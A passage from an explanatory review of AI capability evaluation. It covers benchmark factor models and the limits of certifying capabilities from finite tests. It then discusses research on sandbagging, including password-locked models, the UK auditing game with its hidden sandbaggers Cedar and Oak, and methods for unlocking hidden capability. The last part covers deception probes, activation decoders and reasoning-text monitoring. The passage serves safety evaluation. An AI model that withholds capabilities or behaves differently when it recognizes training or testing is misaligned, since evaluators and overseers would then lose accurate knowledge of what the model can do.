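so the predicted scores are the same for every model on every test. No further scores on these tests could show whether the model "really" has two separate skills or a general ability with a tilt. Researchers usually choose the rotation with the simplest pattern of loadings, which makes the factors easier to name but isn't evidence that they exist. The choice also changes how important each factor looks. If the factors are uncorrelated and vary equally, arithmetic and vocabulary each account for half of the variation they jointly explain, while the general factor accounts for 60% and the tilt for 40%.

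Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), applied factor models to an unusually large set of results from 4,395 openly available language models, which ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters (weights). Each model answered 19 groups of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark with tasks such as spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects.

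An ordinary five-factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. Ilić and Gignac had found something similar in earlier leaderboard data and called it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspects that such factors are mostly proxies for model size, because models with more parameters tended to score higher on the dominant one (R² = 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect fit). An evaluator learns little about reasoning from a "reasoning factor" that mainly reflects model size, since she could look up the size directly.

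Kearns therefore built a "structured capabilities model", in which model size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores along an S-shaped curve. Its three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, and Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion. However, a version in the thesis with the S-shaped curve but without size gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so most of the change seems to come from the curve. The new factors also still correlate with size (R² between 0.38 and 0.55).

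Kearns then tested how well each method predicts results on a task it has not used. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, learned how they related to the weakest 80% of scores on that task, and predicted the strongest 20%. The mean squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components, which summarize the scores without accounting for measurement error, and 3.561 for size alone.

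Both methods beat size alone on every task, so the scores reflect something besides size. The case for preferring the structured model is much weaker, because its advantage over the rival method was not statistically significant (p = 0.637) and about 70% of the gap came from a single task. Kearns also warns that the data are observational, so they can't establish that the capabilities cause the scores, which the causal theory of validity would require.

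### Starting from the questions

A different approach is to describe what the questions demand before looking at how models do on them. ADELE, a method from 2025, rates how heavily each question draws on each of a list of abilities. It then finds, for each ability, the level of demand at which a model succeeds about half the time. The resulting profile might show that a model can handle advanced knowledge but only short chains of reasoning.

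Factors derived from a population of models can change when the population does, and someone has to name them afterwards. A demand profile uses dimensions named in advance, and an evaluator can produce one for a single model. She can also estimate how a model will do on a new question by rating the question's demands. Both the profile and the estimate depend on accurate ratings. Raters may think a question demands a lot of reasoning when the model can answer it easily for some other reason, and a language model's judgment of difficulty could be quite unlike a person's. The evaluator can partly check for these problems by testing whether success falls as the rated demand rises.

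Researchers can combine the two approaches. Voudouris and colleagues point out that in research on human memory, theory predicts which lists will be hard to recall. People have more trouble when the distracting items are the same as the ones they must remember but in a different order. Researchers then use a statistical model to measure the predicted effect.

### Different conclusions from the same answers

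Jo and Wilson tested how much the choice of statistical model matters in practice. They gave eight tasks to seven small open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and asked each question in 20 different wordings. They describe the score on question i as

score_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + ε_i

where θ_i is the model's underlying performance on the question, s(x_i) is the effect of the particular wording, and ε_i is random error. If a model averages 75%, its underlying performance could be 75% with a neutral wording, or 70% with a wording that adds five points. To separate the two, Jo and Wilson assume that wording effects average out to zero over all the natural ways of asking a question. An ordinary benchmark has only one wording for each question, and the same people tend to write all of them, so there is little reason to expect their effects to cancel.

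Scores on the original wording were up to 15 points above or below the average over rewordings. On a task about judging causes, the smaller of two Qwen models outscored the larger on the original wording, as did the smaller of two Gemma models. Both rankings reversed on the rewordings. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini differed less, by up to about 8 points on a film recommendation task and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions. All these models are now old, so the figures may not hold for the strongest current ones.

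Jo and Wilson also analysed the reworded results under four theories of capability. Average accuracy and item response theory mostly gave the same ranking of models, but differed more in the size of the gaps between them. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on one, because that task's questions were easier.

The other two theories describe capability as a set of skills. For example, a model needs both addition and subtraction to work out 3 + 4 − 1, though it may make a mistake despite having both skills or guess correctly without them. Jo and Wilson decided which skills each of their eight tasks needed and estimated how well each model had mastered those skills. The models did badly at recommending films, which the simpler skill theory could explain only through low estimates of their social reasoning. The other theory also included world knowledge,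 which accounted for many of the same errors, so its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

A developer who believed the first diagnosis might train her model on social situations, while one who believed the second might give it more facts about films. In this experiment, then, the choice of theory had little effect on which model came out ahead but greatly changed the explanation for a model's failures. Jo and Wilson recommend that evaluators publish a card stating what a higher score is supposed to mean and which sources of variation they held fixed. They also recommend repeating the analysis under other plausible theories.

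One reply is that benchmarks are engineering tools, and a team checking whether a new version of a model is better than the previous one may not need a theory of capability. Jo and Wilson accept this, but note that people often reuse the results to make claims about safety or progress.

### From tested questions to untested ones

Even a well-chosen statistical model has to assume that an AI model's answers to the test questions resemble its answers to other questions. This assumption fails badly for a look-up table. A file that lists the 100 questions on a test with their correct answers would score 100% but could not answer any other question. On the score view, it is as capable as any system could be under that protocol, but on the disposition view it has almost no capability, because its success depends on whether a question is in the file and not on how demanding the question is.

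New questions quickly reveal whether a model is only looking up answers in a simple table. If the table covers 1% of the possible questions, the chance that it contains all of ten random ones is 1 in 10²⁰. A table of every sum of two whole numbers below a million would need a trillion entries, which is more than the number of weights in most language models. A model that gets random sums of this kind right is therefore almost certainly doing some sort of calculation. Real models can still behave partly like look-up tables, because their training data may include the questions on a published test.

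A rule with exceptions takes far less space than a table and is much harder to detect. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves results about when a limited number of questions can support a claim about a whole family of tasks, which depends heavily on whether the claim is about an average or a rule.

Averages are the easier case. By a standard statistical bound, about 740 questions are enough to estimate a model's average accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, as long as the evaluator draws them at random from the family she cares about. This holds regardless of how the model works internally.

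An evaluator often cares about several families of questions, or environments, such as questions from different schools. If the environments have no questions in common, she may have to test each one separately, which takes roughly m times as many questions for m environments. If they overlap, she can reuse answers by weighting them differently for each environment. Suppose one school sets equal amounts of algebra and geometry, and another sets 80% algebra and 20% geometry. A model that gets 90% of the algebra and 50% of the geometry right will average 70% at the first school and 82% at the second, and one set of answers is enough to estimate both averages.

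Wu and colleagues show that the number of questions needed is then at most of the order of

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the chance of exceeding it in at least one environment. V, called the χ²-radius, measures how poorly the best single pool of questions covers all the environments. When V is small, going from ten environments to a thousand adds fairly little work. The paper also proves that no method in a broad class can do much better than this, but leaves open whether a method outside that class could.

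A claim that a model follows a rule, such as "this model adds correctly", is false if there is even one exception. There are about 1.1 trillion sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 1,048,575. Suppose a model gets all of them right except for one unbroken run of a million somewhere in the ordered list. An evaluator who doesn't know where to look could ask 270,000 questions and still have about a three in four chance of seeing no mistakes.

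If she chose her questions at random and the model answered them all correctly, she could be 95% confident that it fails, on average, on no more than about 1 in 90,000 sums. But it could still fail on some 12 million sums, so a perfect result would not establish the rule.

Wu and colleagues prove this in general for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. Let n be the number of bits in a question and M the error that the evaluator will tolerate in her count of the failures. If she asks at most T questions and

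T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²

then no method of choosing questions will give her a good enough count with a probability of two thirds for every circuit in the class. The circuits that defeat her can be quite simple. They only have to check whether the input lies between two fixed numbers and fail if it does. She can't escape by asking more questions than it would take to write down a full description of the circuit.

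The theorem assumes that the evaluator can't look inside the system and has no other reason to expect tested and untested answers to agree. If she has such a reason, certification can be easy. For example, she may know that the system computes some parity function, which reports whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string of bits is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the system computes the wrong one, ten random questions will reveal this with a probability of about 99.9%.

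Nobody has a comparable guarantee for language models. Wu and colleagues expect similar impossibility results to hold for them, but have proved them only for circuits. The theorem also doesn't imply that real models have long runs of hidden failures. If a model's mistakes depend on something recognizable, such as how many digits it has to carry, an evaluator who tests sums with a lot of carrying may find them soon. A good theory of what makes tasks demanding would help evaluators predict performance on untested questions from performance on tested ones. It would help much less with a model trained to fail only when a particular phrase appears, because those failures would be unrelated to the question's difficulty.

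## Capabilities that a test fails to show

A model may score low on a hacking test for at least three reasons. It may be unable to do the tasks. It may be able to do them but have failed because of a poor prompt or a missing tool. Or it may have withheld what it can do, because someone trained it to or because it recognized the test and had a motive to do badly. An elicitation gap exists whenever better elicitation would bring out more capability than the test showed.

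Repeating the test under better conditions can help to tell these explanations apart.

| Reason for the low score | Better prompts | Better tools | Training on a few correct examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the capability | Little change | A rise if the tool does the work for the model | Little change, unless the examples give away the answers |
| The evaluator failed to elicit it | Often a rise | A rise if the missing tool was the obstacle | Often a sharp rise |
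| The model withholds it | A rise only if the prompt happens to stop the withholding | Little change | Usually a sharp rise, though the model may still withhold on other tasks |

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't in effect supply the capability. Reasonable prompts can vary a lot in what they bring out. They cite a finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

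If a little training sharply raises a model's score, the evaluator can usually conclude that the original score was too low. She can't yet conclude that the model was withholding anything, since an honest model she had prompted badly could improve just as much.

### Models with a known hidden capability

If a new elicitation method raises a model's score from 45 to 60, it may have brought out everything the model can do, or it may have missed another 30 points. To calibrate the method, researchers have to test it on models whose hidden capabilities they already know. Few natural examples are known, so researchers build such models themselves.

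Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password is the ground truth, so researchers can measure how much of that performance a method recovers without the password. The password-locked models had about 7 billion parameters. Their hidden capabilities were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

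On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives a model much less to learn from than a full solution. With enough good demonstrations, scores came close to those the models reached with the password on every task except explaining faults in code, where a large gap remained. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

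Training on poor demonstrations recovered less of the hidden capability. Models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, outperformed Llama-7B but often scored well below what they achieved with the password. This is a problem for evaluators of very capable models, who may be unable to find anyone to write good demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning is an alternative when nobody can demonstrate a task but someone can mark attempts at it. The model makes many attempts, and the trainers reinforce the successful ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance on the two coding tasks. It worked much less well on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model that rarely found a good solution. One version sampled 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in total. A model that succeeded once in a million attempts would have about a 3% chance of getting any of those right,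 so the trainers would usually have nothing to reinforce.

These experiments measured recovery in models the researchers knew were locked. They did not test whether an evaluator could use the same methods to pick out a locked model from a group of models without locks.

### The UK auditing exercise

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test run at the UK AI Security Institute with outside collaborators. A red team built five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging without knowing how the red team had made them. The two sandbaggers were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that imitated a model about a ninth of the size unless a hidden trigger was present. The blue team also had an honest copy of that smaller model for comparison.

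| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of the small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

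In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the activations. They classified only Oak correctly, and wrote that they were confident Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. (The rules rewarded high probabilities for sandbaggers, which probably inflated the figures.)

Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weak model because the red team had trained it to imitate one. Baobab and Yew were honest models, but they drew suspicion. An AI tool that read the transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on one test as suspicious because it was so close to half. The blue team distrusted Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed, although Yew was just the comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The team had expected the untrusted models to be more capable than the comparison model, so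 when Yew wasn't, they suspected it of hiding capabilities.

Prompting didn't separate the two groups either. Apparently random prompts raised some honest models' scores, and Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did.

In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models. They took one transcript of a stronger model solving a task, trained a model on it repeatedly, and checked whether its score on that kind of task rose. This exposed Cedar. They ran out of time to try the method on the hacking challenges, but Taylor and colleagues later did and found that it raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. When the blue team trained Oak on other kinds of task, its hacking score did not change, so they became less suspicious of it. They classified two of the five models correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

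Training also produced false alarms. Baobab gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. The honest comparison model gained 10 points on one group of reasoning tasks. Such errors matter more when sandbagging is rare. If one model in twenty sandbags, and a method flags every sandbagger and 30% of honest models, only about 15% of the flagged models are sandbagging.

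Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on the tasks being tested to remove any sandbagging, rather than rely on detecting it. This is sensible if the aim is to estimate capability, since the training also improves the performance of honest models that the evaluator has prompted badly. But a developer that does this may never find out whether its model was sandbagging.

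### Disturbing whatever holds a model back

Another approach is to disrupt the mechanism that suppresses a capability. In earlier experiments, adding random noise to a sandbagging model's weights sometimes raised its score, while honest models tended to get worse. When Taylor and colleagues tried this on models they had told to underperform, the best score with noise was typically about twice the original.

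The method did much less for Cedar and Oak. The ratio of the best noisy score to the original averaged 1.09 on tasks where they sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but too small to judge a single model by. Luck alone can also push the ratio above 1, because the method keeps the best result from several noise levels. Mahran predicts that the gain from noise will shrink as tasks need more layers of processing, in which case the method would be least useful on the hardest tasks.

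Two studies from 2026 try more precise changes. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) built 48 sandbagging models from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They used four methods to hide the models' ability to answer multiple-choice science questions: instruction, further training on examples, reinforcement learning, and a technique that also rewrites a model's internal representations whenever the model withholds the ability.

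They propose that early layers record the decision to sandbag along one direction in the activations, and that a later layer reads it and settles on an answer. If so, resetting that direction to its usual honest value should restore the capability, provided the reset comes after the last layer that writes the decision and before the answer is settled. They measured the share recovered as

R = (accuracy after the change − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy)

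Changing a single layer recovered at least 70% of the hidden performance in 28 of the 33 models with one of the simpler locks, and the median recovery was 96%. It failed on all 15 models with rewritten representations, where the median recovery was 2%. For models locked with a password, Tan and colleagues also inserted results stored from when the model processed the password. This restored the full capability, even in the models with rewritten representations. A wrong password in the same format worked equally well, so the models had learned a much looser rule than an exact password check.

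In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters to underperform on MMLU. They studied the models' attention heads, which move information between parts of the text. When the models sandbagged, the connections weakened within groups of heads that normally vary together. The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections.

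Switching off the selected heads recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off random heads did on average, in all 16 combinations of model and grouping method. It also did better than switching off random sets from the same layers or with similar numbers of connections, so neither factor alone explains the gain. When the models were instructed to answer honestly, the same change lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points. This is a useful check for side effects, but it doesn't show how often the method would raise the score of an honest model that had been badly prompted.

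Both studies begin by comparing honest and sandbagging runs of the same model. An auditor who can already get honest runs has much less need for either method. Tan and colleagues leave to future work whether a similar change could be built from the correct answers alone.

### Revealing a capability or creating one

If a score rises after training, the training may have taught the model something new. In the British exercise, training on one demonstration of tic-tac-toe was enough to teach most models to beat their opponent. They scored close to 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves.

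Judging whether examples taught a model something or drew out what it already knew requires considering how much of the answer they contain, as well as how many there are. One worked chemistry problem gives almost no information about the answers to the rest of a science exam. If it greatly raises the model's scores across the exam, the model probably had most of the knowledge already.

A slow rise in performance during training is harder to interpret than a fast one. Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. They locked some after the models had learned the functions, and trained others with the lock in place from the start. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Both groups already had the hidden capability, so needing more data to unlock a capability doesn't show that the extra training created it.

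Evaluators can also limit what the training examples could teach. The models trained on Llama-7B's answers outperformed Llama-7B, and they can't have copied that extra skill from it. In a stricter check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from the same weak model that the locked models were already imitating. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks.

The equally weak honest models that Mahran recommends as a control would also help here. If they improved as much as the suspect model after the same training, the improvement would be poor evidence that the suspect had been hiding abilities. The small model in the British exercise had roughly the same visible abilities as Cedar, but it was much smaller and might have learned less from one example. Evaluators can often find only an even rougher match.

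The small model gained 10 points on the reasoning tasks after training on a coding transcript, the same as after training on one of the reasoning tasks. The code is unlikely to have taught it the answers, so training more likely brought out a capability it already had. Because this model was not withholding that capability, its improvement shows that revealing a capability is different from catching a model that withholds one.

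Measured recovery can also exceed 100%. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 13 points, but training raised it by about 35, a recovery of roughly 270% by the formula above. Either the password didn't release everything Oak could do, or the training added some skill. An evaluator without the password would have seen only the 35-point gain and could have greatly overestimated how much Oak was withholding.

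Adding noise to a model or switching off some of its attention heads gives it no information about the answers, so a repeatable rise in score is good evidence that the capability was already there. The evaluator should still choose which change to make using one set of questions and measure the rise on another, as Tan and colleagues did when choosing which layer to change.

### Do built models resemble natural ones?

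All of these models were told or trained to underperform. Outside the laboratory, a model might withhold a capability to serve a goal of its own, or because of a training mistake. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a developer that tries to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppresses it. Another developer might train a model to stop refusing requests, and the model might instead do the work badly without saying so.

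Models trained to sandbag could be harder to detect than models that develop the behavior on their own. The red team trained the decision to sandbag directly into Cedar and Oak, so neither model had to reason about when to do it. A model that had to work this out might reveal its plan in its written reasoning.

Models trained to hide a capability could also be easier to unlock than models with their own reasons to sandbag. A model of the second kind might perform well whenever it recognized that it was being trained and continue to underperform elsewhere. It might also fail so consistently that reinforcement learning would have no successes to reinforce. Greenblatt and colleagues add that they had trained their models to be especially good at the hidden tasks. This may have made good answers easier to elicit than they would be in a model without that training.

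Even models that researchers set up to underperform behave differently from one another. Llama-3-8B, told to underperform on a multiple-choice test, picked option E or F 58% of the time, according to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). That pattern might expose a crude sandbagger, but it could partly reflect how the test arranges its options, and a more sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers. Cedar showed no such obvious pattern. Noise worked well on models instructed to fail but poorly on Cedar and Oak, and changing one layer worked on three kinds of lock but not the fourth. If results carry over this badly between models that researchers set up, there is little reason to expect them to carry over to a model that sandbags unprompted.

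A more natural experiment is to give a model a reason to do badly and see whether it does. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives a model a harmless test but describes it as a stand-in for a test of dangerous capabilities. The model is told that models that score too well will lose their capacity for sabotage. There is no password to provide the ground truth, so the paper uses only questions the same model answered correctly in a plain version of the test.

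That is a reasonable baseline, but some of the later drop will be due to chance. A model with a 70% chance of getting each of 100 questions right would answer about 70 correctly the first time, and only about 49 of those correctly again. Repeating the plain test would show how large a drop to expect without sandbagging.

### What a negative result supports

Mahran proved that even if a model still fails after better prompts, better tools and further training, its behaviour alone can't establish that it lacks the ability unless the evaluator assumes it is cooperating. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumption that their elicitation was adequate, and to let outside experts review the defence.

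If evaluators can't get a model to show a dangerous capability, they may assume that it won't show that capability in use. This assumption is probably easier to defend when the danger is misuse by people. Evaluators can work with a version of the model that has no safety training, and can train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. If evaluators with those advantages can't get the model to help with an attack, a member of the public probably can't either. The argument becomes much weaker if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, because attackers can then train the model too.

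When the danger is that a model will act on its own, there is no human attacker to compare with. Evaluators would have to get close to the limit of what the model can do, and Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could justify claiming they had. Training is also least reliable for some of the abilities that matter most. For example, there may be no good demonstrations of open-ended research and no reliable way to grade it.

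A negative result is therefore more useful if the evaluator reports the prompts, tools, training examples, number of attempts and time spent, and says which hidden capabilities the same effort has recovered in other models. Suppose her method succeeds as often as the one-layer change did on the simpler locks, in 28 of 33 cases. It would then fail on about 15% of models that withhold the capability, and would nearly always recover nothing from models that lack it. If she initially thought withholding and lacking the capability were equally likely, a failure to recover anything should lower her probability of withholding from 50% to about 13%. For the fourth kind of lock, on which the one-layer change failed every time, the same result should leave her probability at 50%.

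## Reading internal states from activations, reasoning text and self-reports

When better prompts and extra training fail to raise a model's score, an evaluator can look for other signs that the model is holding back by examining its activations, reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, or asking it directly. To trust any of these methods, the evaluator needs to know what results it gives in cases where she already knows whether the model is holding back.

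### Training a linear probe

Suppose researchers want a probe that reads whether a model treats a statement as true. They collect a few thousand statements, label each one true or false, and run them through the model. For each statement they save the activations at one layer, usually those for the last token, as a list of several thousand numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

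p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probe gives high probabilities to true statements and low ones to false statements, while the language model stays the same. The researchers then test the probe on statements left out of training.

If there were only two activations, training might produce weights of 1 and −1, with b at zero. A statement with activations 2 and 1 would then get a total of 1, which gives p = 73%. A statement with activations 5 and 4 would get the same total, although the model would be in a quite different state. Mahran concludes more generally that identical probe readings on both sides of a distinction don't prove that the distinction is absent from the model.

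A probe can also do well on its test statements while tracking the wrong property. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a retest of probes that Azaria and Mitchell had built the year before. The probes were highly accurate on sentences such as "Penguins can fly", but the dataset contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. This happened even when they included some negated sentences in the probes' training data.

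Adding negations to a dataset is easy, but other confounds are harder to remove. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and on those statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists. Disputed questions would separate truth from these properties, but they can't go into the test set because there is no agreed answer to check the probe against.

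### Standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for treating an internal representation as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

The first requirement is accuracy, meaning that readings should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. The model can still have false beliefs, because Herrmann and Levinstein intend accuracy as a starting point. Similarly, someone learning to interpret an unknown language first assumes that a speaker is right about whether it is raining, and only later works out what she thinks about monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable given the training data instead, but reasonableness is harder to test, and true beliefs better explain why a model performs well.

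A reading of a belief is coherent if it stays the same when a statement is reworded and changes appropriately when the statement is negated or joined to another. Researchers can test this without knowing whether the statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Burns and colleagues used a version of coherence to find beliefs in 2022, but their method also failed on negated sentences. Coherence alone is not enough to identify beliefs, because a reading that tracks "most Westerners believe this" would be almost as coherent as one that tracks "this is true".

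A representation is uniform if one way of reading it works for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Uniformity matters mainly because it would let an evaluator use a probe in areas where she can't check the answers. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity. The direction corresponding to truth seemed to differ between positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

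The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. Marks and Tegmark tested this by changing activations that supposedly encoded "true" into ones that encoded "false", and checking whether the model became worse at judging whether statements were true. If no representation meets the four standards reasonably well, Herrmann and Levinstein think it probably isn't useful to say that the model has beliefs.

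### Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A property can be decodable from activations even if it doesn't affect the output. For example, when a model reads a letter, its activations may carry traces of the writer's dialect through many layers, and a probe could detect them even if the model's answer depends only on the letter's content. To find out whether a property affects the output, researchers have to change the activations that encode it and check whether the output changes.

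The simplest change is steering, which adds a multiple of some direction v to the activations during a run:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens whatever v represents, and a negative α weakens it. Ablation removes the component along v. Researchers can also swap two concepts by exchanging their amounts in the activations.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran many such tests for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced the work to general readers in July. Instead of training a probe on labelled examples, they calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer would affect the words the model goes on to say. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts, giving one matrix of derivatives, J, for each layer. The readout for an activation h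 is then

scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where norm rescales the numbers, W is the matrix that the model normally uses to score possible next tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends, on average, to make the model say. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this type, swapping the unstated intermediate word produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

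The swap might have worked only because the direction for "ant" contained some of the direction for "6". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the unstated animal took effect noticeably earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model works out the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs.

The researchers also found a property that was decodable but unused in some tasks. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish that never named its language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, but changing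 it affected only some of the answers.

To continue the passage, the model must have had another representation of the passage's language that the swap didn't change. A failed swap therefore shows only that the task doesn't depend on the representation the researchers changed.

The lens also missed information that the model was using. When the model continued a text whose lines had a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but the lens showed no numbers. When the model was asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty points in the prompt. Swapping the forties for sixties changed this answer to 65, though the same swap had left the line breaks unchanged. An evaluator who relied on the lens alone would have concluded that the model wasn't tracking line length when it wrote the continuation.

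A conventional probe can also mislead because most of what it reads may have little effect on the answer. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a probe for each unspoken step by averaging activations from prompts that implied it. They then split each probe into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder changed it 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from altering the lens part indirectly.

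Even a successful intervention may not establish what a representation means. Suppose that weakening a direction labelled "planning a cyberattack" makes a model worse at planning cyberattacks. The direction might instead represent long technical plans in general, in which case it would also be active during ordinary debugging. To support the narrower label, researchers would need to check that the direction is inactive during similar but harmless tasks, and that changing it does not affect performance on those tasks.

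### Decoders that answer in words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary English.

The oracle's prompt gives the layer that the activations came from, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, software adds one saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

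h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

The formula scales v to the same length as h, so that activations from different layers arrive at a similar strength.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about hidden instructions given to the model, such as what tone it had been told to adopt. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, it predicted the words just before or after those whose activations it received. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took 10 hours on one high-end graphics chip.

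Karvonen and colleagues checked the oracles' answers using models with planted secrets. Twenty of the models had been trained to give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On models that followed instructions written in code without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. However, a method that used only prompts outperformed the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret.

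A decoder could score well by simply recovering the text the model had just read. To test for this, the researchers taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people and then prompted them with only a person's name. When asked about that person's favourite food or sport, the oracles were right about 14% of the time for the three openly available models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An openly available model used as an oracle without training was right about 5% of the time.

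Those low figures are difficult to interpret because a wrong answer may mean either that the oracle missed the fact or that the activations didn't represent it. The researchers knew what they had taught the models, but not whether a model's activations represented, say, a favourite food when the model had read only a name. The models that had learned the facts answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

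Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty, tend to answer even when they have little evidence. Every model in the secret-word test had a secret, so the 21% measures only how often the oracle finds a word when there is one. An evaluator would also need to know how often it reports a secret word for a model that has none.

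### False alarms for rare states

As with sandbagging, false alarms matter more when the state an evaluator is looking for is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of the runs in which a model is deceiving its user and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the model deceives in 1 of every 1,000 runs, then 100,000 runs divide up as follows:

| | Probe fires | Probe stays quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
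| Model is deceiving | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Model is not deceiving | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are correct, or about 9%, so a single alarm doesn't show that the model was deceiving. The probe is still useful because it lets an investigator find most of the deception by studying about 1,100 runs instead of 100,000.

On a dataset in which half the examples were deceptive, about 99% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. Published results on balanced datasets can therefore make a probe look far more reliable than it would be in use. Evaluators can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the probe fires. If this cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the catch rate to 70%, about 41% of alarms would be correct, but the probe would miss 30 deceptive cases instead of 5.

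### When reasoning text carries the computation

Many current models write a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before they answer. An evaluator can read this text directly or use a monitor, usually another language model, to assess what the first model was doing. How much the text reveals depends partly on whether the model needed to write it.

A standard language model does a fixed number of layers of arithmetic for each token. If a problem takes more dependent steps than fit into those layers, the model has to write down an intermediate result and then process it as part of its input. Short problems don't require this. When the Anthropic researchers gave Opus 4.5 the sum "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. Someone reading the output would have seen only the final answer.

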